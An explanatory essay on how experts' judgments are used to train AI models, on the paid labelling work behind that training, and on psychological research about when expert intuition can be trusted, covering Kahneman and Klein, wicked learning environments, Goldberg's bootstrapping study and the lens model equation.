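# Expert intuition and the training of AI on human judgment

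## How human judgment enters AI training

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the evidence that prompted it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied the intuitions of experts such as chess masters, nurses, fire commanders and clinical psychologists, and have found some remarkably accurate and others close to worthless. That research now also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because companies that build AI systems pay experts to show their models how to do professional work, grade what the models produce, and write down what makes work good. The strengths and faults of those experts' judgment pass, in some form, into the models.

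The models are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A model with only that training can continue a text in many ways, some useful and some not. Further training pushes it towards the continuations people want, and human judgment enters this training in four ways.

### The four routes

Suppose a man asks a chatbot on a Saturday whether his 78-year-old father, who has been confused since yesterday but has no fever, can wait until his appointment on Monday. Most doctors would want the father seen at once. Confusion that comes on within a day or so in an old man can be the first sign of an infection or a stroke, and the lack of a fever does little to rule out either. A company can use a doctor's judgment in several ways to train its model to answer this question as a good doctor would.

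The doctor can write the answer herself. Her answer is then a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task, and the developers train the model to predict it word by word. This is behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the usual data as pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is a state and *a* is the action the expert took in it. The learner uses these pairs to approximate the expert's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the state is the son's question plus the words of the answer so far, and the action is the next word.

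The pairs contain less than the expert knew. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the learner receives only the choice "turn right", even if a fuller record would have been 80% right and 20% left. Similarly, the doctor's text shows that she sent the father to hospital, but not how close a call it was or which words in the question decided it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also write that imitation learning generally aims to match the expert, and only some methods add ways to outperform them.

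Writing good answers takes time. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers collect human preferences, that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. So the developers have the model write two replies to the son and ask the doctor to choose. She picks the shorter one, which tells him to get his father to a hospital today and explains why in two lines. The other goes through nine possible causes and ends by suggesting a doctor's visit if the confusion persists.

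Some interfaces also ask raters how much better the preferred response is. In its early work, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. The public comparison site Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, most developers then discard the degree of preference and train only on the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

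Thousands of such choices go into training a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings as a single number. This uses a statistical formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into scores. The first model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The doctor's choice doesn't include her reasons. She may have weighed medical soundness, tone and length, but the single number combines them in proportions that nobody recorded. Lambert's point about the ease of judging holds only where the rater can see what makes the better answer better. Someone without medical training might well have preferred the answer with nine causes.

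A third way is to have the doctor write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. It might award points for telling the son to seek help today and for asking about slurred speech or a drooping face, and deduct points for treating the absence of fever as good news. A person or another language model checks each new reply against the rubric, and the total score becomes the training signal. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Rubrics appeal in large part because one rubric can grade any number of replies that the doctor never sees. But it can include only the standards she can state, and the grader has to interpret her words as she meant them.

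In the last route, no person does the grading. If the task is to write a program, the developers can run it and see whether it passes its tests. For a math problem, they can compare the final answer with the known one. Lambert gives the simpler example of a request to describe the ocean using only lowercase letters, where a line of code can check whether the model complied. Developers call this kind of training signal a verifiable reward.

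A program cannot check an answer to the son's question as he asked it, so someone would have to recast the question. The model might be given the same facts and asked to choose between emergency care, a visit within the day, the Monday appointment and rest at home, and a program would compare its choice with an answer key. Expert judgment still enters, but earlier, when someone picks the case, the four options and the correct answer. The check automates the opinion of doctors if a panel of them supplied that answer, but it rests on outcomes if the answer came from hospital records of what turned out to be wrong with patients like the father. Either way, the exercise leaves out part of the original task, which was to tell a worried man something he did not want to hear.

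Lambert sorts the routes by whether a right answer exists. Demonstrations and automatic checks require one, and developers use preferences when there is none, as when judging which of two poems is better. Much professional work involves both kinds of question. There is a right answer about how urgent the father's case is, and it may be known by Monday, but there is no single right way to explain it to the son, although some ways are plainly worse than others.

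### From crowd workers to paid specialists

Developers combine these routes, and the emphasis has shifted over time. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, attributes much of ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of workers who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and scored its replies. Chatbots trained on such scores became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a model could test its code and try again if it failed. No comparable test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy. According to the feature, companies have spent billions of dollars trying to create such tests by paying professionals to write rubrics, which describe in detail what counts as doing a job well.

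A single job can involve several routes. The feature follows a writer under the name Katya, who lost her work in content marketing to AI and signed on with Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing everything that made the answer ideal. Each person thus produced a demonstration and a rubric in one sitting. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. The company cancelled the project within days, and her next assignment was to grade real conversations with a chatbot on its tone and how well it followed instructions. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) reproduces a recruiting email for a similar mix of work, in which contractors write prompts and reference answers and grade model output.

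Outsiders cannot tell in what proportions the leading laboratories mix the routes. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of this stage of training. Laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private, though OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a full set in 2022 and later took it down. Lambert also says that in a typical contract, worth about half a million dollars, the buyer discards much of the first batches of data while the two sides are still working out what they want.

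Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small online tasks, and more than 500,000 people once had access to its paid work, which included tagging images and transcribing, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times, Krista Pawloski, who started there in 2008, recalls labelling a photograph of a cloud with words like "sky" and "daylight" and, on another day, saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Many people, including Kauffman herself, nonetheless relied on the site as a full-time job (Kauffman, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). By the time Amazon closed it on September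 30, 2026, competitors such as Mercor had taken a growing share of the market.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting platform that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. It changed course when AI developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce training data. It now recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers, and has placed tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The company gave its average as $86, with about $2 million paid out each day. By August, it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These are largely the company's own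 numbers. If they are roughly right, the average contractor gets about $133 a day, or an hour and a half of work at the January average rate, so this is probably a sideline for most of them.

Calling this work "specialist" also overstates the expertise some of it involves. Horgan's email invited him to join a network of "Generalist" experts. Many of the conversations Katya graded seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English, and had little to do with copywriting. On her first project, nobody told her whose model she was training or what the work was for, so she could hardly find out whether her answers and criteria had improved anything.

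### Intuition as recognition

A company buys from a doctor both knowledge she could recite, which textbooks already contain, and her ability to notice things at a glance. Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the modern psychology of thinking, explained this second part in 1992, concluding that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, the situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer.

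The idea grew out of research on chess. Grand masters quickly spotted the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. Simon and a colleague estimated that a master has learned to recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on the board, so a good move can come to mind before any calculation. Researchers who otherwise disagree about experts have since accepted the definition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying how well fire commanders decide under pressure, but both endorse it in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They value it partly because it makes intuition less mysterious. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired.

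Another of Kahneman and Klein's everyday examples is hearing fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. A friend calls, and within a sentence you think she is exhausted. Something in the sound prompted the thought, perhaps a flatter pitch or a longer pause before she answered. Each of these is a cue, a feature of the situation that a judge can use, knowingly or not. The criterion is the true state or later outcome that the judgment is meant to predict, in this case whether she really is exhausted. If she is only bored, the cues have misled you. Years of her calls have given you tacit knowledge, which shows in how often you are right, but which you could not write down fully enough for a stranger to hear the same thing. Kahneman and Klein insist that it must still be possible in principle to specify the cues, even when the person who relies on them does not know what they are.

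The doctor who reads the son's message is in a similar position. "Since yesterday" may well be the cue. It reminds her of other old patients who became confused overnight, and she reaches her answer, today rather than Monday, before she has gone through any reasons. Her demonstration then contains both the cue and the answer, but it doesn't mark which words were the cue. Her choice between two replies records which one she preferred, but not what she recognized. A rubric captures the cues she can name. An automatic check doesn't need her cues if someone has established the criterion.

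Simon saw no obstacle to building recognition into a computer. A program could store a large set of rules of the form "if these cues are present, give this answer". The difficulty was getting experts to state the cues they used so that these could be written into rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already argued that people know more than they can tell. A model that learns from examples does not need anyone to write the rules.

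This raises two questions. The first is when an expert's judgment is worth copying. A hunch with no relevant experience behind it can feel exactly like a skilled one, and Kahneman and Klein trust intuition only where the environment is regular and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn it. The second is whether learning machines overcame the problem of unspoken knowledge or found a way around it that works for only some kinds of skill.

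## When expert intuition can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein had opposite attitudes to experts when they began working together on expert intuition, and they expected to disagree. Several years later, in a 2009 paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", they concluded that sound intuition requires both a regular environment and an adequate chance to learn its regularities.

### Two traditions and their experts

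Klein helped found naturalistic decision making, a school that studies experienced people at work. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues wanted to know how fire commanders made good decisions when they had no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed they would narrow the choice to two.

Suppose a commander arrives at a house with a fire in the basement. He recognizes the kind of fire, and his first thought is to send a crew through the front door and down the stairs. He imagines carrying out the plan. If he pictures it working, he gives the order. If he pictures the floor giving way, he changes the plan, perhaps by attacking the fire through a basement window. If no easy change would save it, he tests the next plan that occurs to him. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

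Only the first step is intuitive, since the commander then tests the plan slowly and deliberately. Chess researchers still argue about how much each kind of thinking contributes. According to *Intuition in chess*, a 2023 study of world-class players, some researchers think their colleagues have overrated intuition.

Researchers later found the same pattern in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. These studies describe how experienced people decide, but they are weaker evidence of how well, because the researchers usually picked their experts by reputation. The school also studied failures. It took shape after the American warship USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which led the Navy to start a research program on decisions under stress.

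Kahneman came from the research on heuristics and biases, which looks for systematic errors in judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training using interviews and field tests. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how the man would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. He found an explanation in a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, who had shown that simple formulas predicted better than clinicians in almost every comparison. The participants in Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky were experts in statistics, including two textbook authors. They knew the rules for calculating sample sizes but chose poor ones when they relied on intuition.

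Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on fields like physics, where the material does not change. He attributed much of the dispute about whether experts are any good to this difference. If he was right, it makes little sense to ask how good experts are in general without asking what their tasks are like.

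### What validity means

Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if it has "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. But public information about a company probably contains no sign of where its share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on any such sign and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust a fire commander's hunch about a building over a trader's hunch about a stock.

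Validity in this sense is a property of the environment. The signs of a collapse exist whether or not any firefighter has learned them. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a measure of this validity, *R*ₑ, from the tradition of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. To calculate it, a researcher usually finds the weighting of all the available cues that best predicts the outcome, then correlates those predictions with the actual outcomes. For a fair coin toss, *R*ₑ is zero. An *R*ₑ of 0.5 means the best weighting accounts for a quarter of the variation in outcomes (0.5² = 0.25). A judge who weighs the same cues in her head cannot do better than that for long, however much she practices.

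A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples. Suppose a poker player must pay $20 to stay in a hand, with one chance in four of winning $100. She will lose three times out of four, but over many such hands she gains an average of 0.25 × $100 − 0.75 × $20 = $10 per hand, so she is right to pay. Skill in poker means recognizing good bets, even though many of them lose.

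A task's difficulty is also separate from its validity, which is how reliably the available cues predict the outcome. Chess and telling dogs from cats are both highly valid tasks, but chess is extremely hard, while small children can tell dogs from cats. A coin toss is hard to predict only in the sense that there is nothing to learn.

A small change in the question can turn a valid task into an invalid one. In Larrick and Feiler's example, a financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock is worth, because earnings, growth and competition all bear on it and a fairly simple rule gets close to the market's view. Predicting whether the price will rise from there, which is what her clients most want to know, is a different task, and over large samples almost nobody does it reliably. Sports experts can likewise estimate the margin by which one football team should beat another, but they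 cannot say which teams will do better than that estimate. In both cases, the market price or the published margin already reflects the good cues, because so many competent people have used them.

### What feedback adds to practice

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which Kahneman and Klein describe as long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Practice exposes a person to cues, but she needs feedback to learn which cues went with which outcomes.

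Larrick and Feiler compare weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. A forecaster studies pressure, wind and conditions elsewhere, and gives a probability of rain for the next 24 hours. A day later, she knows whether it rained, and the definition of rain doesn't change from day to day. She does this for years. In a 1977 study, it rained 90% of the times that forecasters had given a 90% chance. A psychologist who makes a diagnosis may never learn for certain whether the patient had the condition.

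Fast feedback matters partly because other causes have less time to affect the outcome. An emergency physician who hears months later that a patient recovered cannot easily tell whether her treatment was the reason. Other doctors have treated the patient since, and the patient may or may not have followed their advice.

The amount of practice matters too, although the figure of 10,000 hours is easy to misread. Larrick and Feiler explain that researchers arrived at it by finding people who were already experts and counting their hours, so it describes gifted people who kept going. Some chess grandmasters needed only 3,000 hours. People also stop improving if their cases never get harder. If a doctor sees only simple cases for 20 years, much of her experience repeats what she already knew.

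Experts don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. Medical students learn what thousands of earlier studies found, then practice applying it on hospital rounds, where a senior doctor corrects them immediately. Pilots practice for rare emergencies in a simulator. Such training makes the second condition easier to meet than it sounds, but it also makes students dependent on what their profession believes, even when it is wrong, as it was during the centuries when doctors taught each other that bloodletting worked.

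### Wicked environments

In some environments, people not only fail to gain skill but learn wrong intuitions from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments wicked. One of his examples, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is a highly regarded doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. To check, he felt the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of the patients did develop typhoid, because he had infected them.

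By the usual signs, this doctor was learning well. He made many predictions and soon got clear feedback on whether they were right. But he could not learn from that feedback what would have happened if he had left the patients alone.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later made the idea more precise in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. They compare the information a person has while learning, *L*, with the information that matters when she applies what she learned, *T*. The environment is kind if *L* and *T* closely match, and wicked if *L* is only part of *T*, if *L* contains things outside *T*, if the two overlap only partly, or if they have nothing in common. The typhoid doctor's *L* contained infections he had caused, while his predictions were about patients who would have fallen ill anyway.

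Missing information is probably a more common problem. A manager sees how the people she hired perform, but not how the people she rejected would have performed. If she prefers graduates of famous universities and most of her hires do well, she may conclude that the preference works, even though the rejected candidates might have done just as well.

Shopkeepers have the same problem when they estimate demand from sales. Suppose a shop stocks 100 shirts a month, and customers want 80 one month and 140 the next. The manager sees sales of 80 and 100, which average 90, although demand averaged 110. Larrick and Feiler summarize a 2013 study by Feiler, Tong and Larrick in which people underestimated average demand even when they had training in the basic principles and an incentive to be accurate. This result supports Hogarth's view that the fault can lie in the task.

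The judge's own decisions can also change the evidence, as they did on the typhoid ward. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* (2026) describes how selected athletes get coaching, funding and visibility, while the others often lose the chance to show what they could have done. If this support turns a mediocre teenager into a good athlete, the selector who picked the teenager may credit her own eye for talent.

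Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, to include feedback that is late or ambiguous. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because late or ambiguous feedback may only keep a person from improving, while misleading feedback gives her a wrong intuition and a record that seems to confirm it. A doctor who advises callers like the worried son could get both kinds. If she sends the father to hospital and he recovers, she may not know whether he would have recovered at home. If she tells another caller to wait and the patient has a stroke on Sunday, a different hospital may admit him and she may never hear of it.

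Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. For this doctor, someone could follow up with every caller, including those she told to wait, and send her the results.

### Skill at some tasks and not at others

Shanteau reviewed evidence on a wide range of professions and sorted them by how well their experienced members performed. The table gives the lists as Kahneman and Klein report them.

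| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

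Most of the experts who perform well judge things, while most of those who perform poorly judge what people will do. Shanteau also found that experts do better when outcomes are predictable, tasks recur, feedback is available and what they are judging doesn't change. A soil sample keeps the same composition after it is examined, but a job candidate may behave quite differently once hired. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) also uses features of the task to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than in others.

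Some professions appear on both lists, which shows a weakness in sorting experts by profession. An auditor may be very good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that people in a profession have real skill at some of its tasks and none at others, and they think it is the norm. Even weather forecasters, the standard example of good judgment, predict temperature and rain better than hail.

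Klein had in mind experts who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat protection. In his experience, good experts often notice that something does not fit and slow down. Kahneman had in mind professionals who use familiar knowledge for a new purpose. For example, a psychotherapist may know a patient well and have had plenty of feedback on what upsets him this week. That knowledge comes to mind just as easily when someone asks how the patient will be in five years, a question on which she has had almost no feedback. Kahneman's case seems more dangerous, because nothing about the patient looks unusual, so nothing prompts her to stop.

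Skill can depend on how the information is presented. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, did better with the photograph if they read the list first, probably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether they had it alone or before the photograph. Apparently the list disrupted the way they normally picked out the relevant features. A typed message about a confused old man is closer to the list than to the photograph, so a doctor's bedside skill may not fully carry over to reading one.

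### Why confidence is a poor guide

A baseless hunch can feel like a skilled one because both come from memory, quickly and without effort. Kahneman and Klein conclude that even experts cannot reliably tell the two apart.

One of their examples concerns Julie, a college student who is about to graduate and could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to college grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average for all students. People have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and turned the answer into a grade. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, and people usually don't realize they are doing it.

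A person's confidence in a judgment depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and much less on how good it is. Suppose a recruiter reads a candidate's cover letter, hears the same story in an interview, and then hears it again from a referee whom the candidate has briefed. She feels sure because the three accounts agree, but they all come from the candidate, so the second and third add almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy, repetitive evidence like this produces too much confidence. Other people then tend to believe the judgment because the person sounds so sure.

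Some definitions of intuition exclude baseless hunches, which hides the problem that a person who has such a hunch cannot tell it from an intuition. For example, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who defines intuition as a feeling "based on long experience".

Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses come close to matching their stated confidence to their results. They see clear outcomes often, so they can learn how sure to be as well as what to predict. Kahneman and Klein similarly note that engineers and weather forecasters often decline questions outside their competence and name someone who knows more. Stated confidence can therefore be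 informative, but mainly from people whose past predictions someone could check. For everyone else, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it.

### Political forecasts as a test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting long-range forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced experts. He published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as only marginally better than novices.

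Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' failure to the environment. They argue that if so many experts consistently fail to beat amateurs, the task itself is probably impossible. They add that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

That is a good reason to doubt very long forecasts, but the experts also lacked useful feedback, which could also explain their failure. A forecast about the next decade takes a decade to check, and by then the forecaster can often say that she was nearly right or that something unforeseeable intervened. Experts with poor feedback would fail to beat amateurs even if good cues existed.

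Tetlock's later work helps separate the two explanations. From 2011, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The questions had definite answers, usually within a year. The volunteers gave probabilities, which they could revise, and the organizers scored every forecast. In its simplest form, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the formula heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

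The organizers called the best 2% or so superforecasters. As a group, they kept their lead in later years, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Volunteers randomly assigned to a short training course also forecast better than those who received no training. Some political events therefore had cues that people could learn to use, and politics was partly predictable over months even though it had looked unpredictable at long range.

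The superforecasters' success fits the account of Kahneman and Klein, who had called only long-range political forecasting close to impossible. But it isn't a clean test of that account, because the tournament both shortened the time range and improved the feedback, and a comparison with Tetlock's earlier experts cannot show how much each change contributed. Superforecasters were also the best of a very large pool, so practice only partly explains their success. They usually worked deliberately, looking up how often similar events had happened and revising their numbers as news came in. Their success is therefore better evidence that people can learn to forecast politics than that anyone should trust a political hunch.

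### Knowing in advance

A skeptic could say that Kahneman and Klein's account explains success only afterwards, because whether an environment counts as valid depends on how well experts did in it. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity is not always easy to determine, and that nobody could be sure what Tetlock would find when he began his research.

A researcher can judge validity without looking at the experts, either by measuring how well the available cues predict the criterion, as *R*ₑ does, or by reasoning from how the environment works, as in the argument about share prices. Neither is always possible. The measure covers only recorded cues, so a low value may mean that the researcher missed the cue that good experts use. It also requires a known criterion, and the quality of a legal brief or of a doctor's explanation to a frightened family may have no measurable outcome apart from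 what other people think of it.

Baseball is a harder case for the account. Kahneman and Klein themselves describe how scouts overlooked important information and gave too much weight to a player's appearance, despite ample opportunity to learn. Larrick and Feiler add that professional teams long overvalued speed compared with patience and power in hitting, until statistical analysis changed their minds. Experienced people therefore missed valid cues for decades. A defender could reply that scouts got slow and one-sided feedback, since they rarely saw what became of the players they had turned down. That may well be right, but it is easy to find fault with the feedback after experts have failed. The conditions would be more useful for predicting expert performance if someone rated the feedback before measuring how well the experts did.

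Researchers have done little of this testing since 2009. The demand experiment is one of the better tests, because its researchers set up the faulty feedback themselves and then observed the error. Other work applies the conditions more than it tests them. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (2023), for example, starts from these conditions to discuss how sports staff can develop sound intuition.

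A second objection concerns how researchers identify experts. In Klein's tradition, they mostly ask colleagues. A fire captain counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would have spread less had he been there. Larrick and Feiler warn that this method can favor people whose reasoning is impressive but has no link to results. An astrologer can be consistent and eloquent, and other astrologers may admire her for it. Larrick and Feiler prefer to reserve the word "expert" for people who repeatedly perform better than others.

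Kahneman and Klein reply that colleagues' opinions are good enough to separate highly competent people from mediocre ones, if the consensus reflects real success. They also point out that Klein's school judges professionals against the best people in their field, while Kahneman's judges them against the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can be much more accurate than a novice but still less accurate than a formula.

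A reputation among colleagues is good evidence of a fire captain's skill, because those colleagues are at the same fires and see how far they spread. It is much weaker evidence of a psychotherapist's skill, because colleagues rarely see therapists work or learn what became of their patients, and may have little to judge by except how convincingly they talk. Companies that buy expert judgment to train AI face the same difficulty when they recruit by license, job title and reputation. A medical license is evidence that a doctor has learned what her profession knows, but much weaker evidence that she ever found out which patients she had wrongly told to wait.

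## Why a copy of a judge can beat the judge

Paul Meehl's 1954 book started a long argument about clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person studies the facts of a case and combines them in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them, usually by multiplying each fact by a fixed weight and adding the results. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although, as Kahneman and Klein note, they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

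Later evidence is slightly more favorable to clinicians. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies on human health and behavior. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them, the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice because it costs almost nothing to use.

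To build such a formula, someone has to know how past cases turned out, and often nobody does. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. He only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so he doesn't have the outcomes he would need to calculate the right weights. Goldberg thought that even without them, replacing the psychologist with a statistical model of his own past judgments might improve the predictions. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping.

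### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

Goldberg tested the idea on data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had all taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire scored on 11 scales, and each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis against which judgments could be checked. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the 11 scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked a task that seemed to suit clinicians, because clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended on the pattern of the others, which a simple weighted sum would miss.

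For each clinician, Goldberg ran a linear regression, which finds the 11 weights that best reproduce that clinician's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses in this step. The resulting formula was a copy of the clinician, in that it predicted how the clinician would rate any set of scores. Goldberg then measured how strongly the ratings of each clinician and each copy correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical clinician scored 0.28 and the typical copy 0.31. Of the 29 copies, 25 were more accurate than their clinicians, and no clinician was much more accurate than his copy.

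Goldberg also tested the copies on patients they had not been fitted to. When he built them from a seventh of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the copies were more accurate 79% of the time. When he built them from a tenth of the cases (86 patients), they were more accurate 72% of the time.

The gain was small, and 0.31 is still poor compared with the 0.46 reached by the best possible weighting of the 11 scores. Any gain is surprising, because everything in the copy came from the clinician. Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". He gets bored, tired or distracted, and rates the same scores differently on different occasions. This is a form of noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, either between judges or within one judge. The copy always gives the same scores the same rating. Kahneman and Klein consider noise the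 only plausible explanation of the result.

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than a copy of a typical clinician. A copy of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But averaging requires 29 people to judge every new case, whereas a copy of one clinician requires only that person to judge a few hundred cases once.

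### The lens model equation

Suppose a doctor reads 200 messages like the one from the worried son and rates how urgent each case is. A researcher records a few cues from each message, such as the patient's age, how suddenly the confusion began and whether there is a fever. Later she finds out how ill each patient was. She can now fit two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the doctor's ratings and one to predict the actual illness. The lens model, which goes back to Brunswik, compares the two. Its equation, in a form published in 1964, is:

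accuracy = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation:

- Accuracy is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and how ill the patients were.
- *R*ₑ is the measure of validity from the previous section, the correlation between the best weighted sum of the cues and how ill the patients were.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the doctor's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is high if she applies the same weights every time.
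- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if her weights resemble the right ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the patients she rates higher than her usual weights imply also tend to be sicker than the best weights imply.

The term with *C* covers good judgment that a weighted sum cannot express. The doctor may know that the lack of a fever is reassuring in a child but means little in a man of 78. Or she may react to something in the son's wording that the researcher did not record.

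The copy is the weighted sum that predicts the doctor's ratings. It applies its weights perfectly, so its *R*ₛ is 1. The second half of the equation is then zero, because √(1 − 1²) = 0, and the copy's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. Compared with the doctor, the copy gains accuracy from being consistent but loses whatever *C* contributed.

Suppose *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both 0.7 and *G* is 0.9, so the doctor's weights are nearly right. If *C* is 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44, while her copy's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If *C* is 0.5, the second half of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.51, or about 0.26, which raises her accuracy to 0.70, higher than her copy's. The two are equally accurate when *C* is about 0.37.

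A copy can also beat the judge and still be useless, because it applies the judge's wrong weights with perfect consistency. If *G* is 0.3 and *C* is 0, the doctor scores 0.15 and her copy scores 0.21.

Goldberg's figures show why his copies won so narrowly. For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. Departing from their own weights lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 0.07, but they regained nearly 0.05 through *C*, so they were not entirely wrong to look for patterns among the scores.

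A low *R*ₛ can mean that a doctor is inconsistent, or that she consistently follows a rule too complicated for a weighted sum to reproduce. To tell which, a researcher has to give her the same cases twice. Goldberg cites a decade of studies in which linear formulas predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own repeated ratings agreed with each other. This suggests that inconsistency was mostly to blame, at least in tasks like his.

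### When experts keep up with their copies

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, applied the equation to almost 320,000 judgments on 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks.) The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their linear copies, so Goldberg's result was not peculiar to his study.

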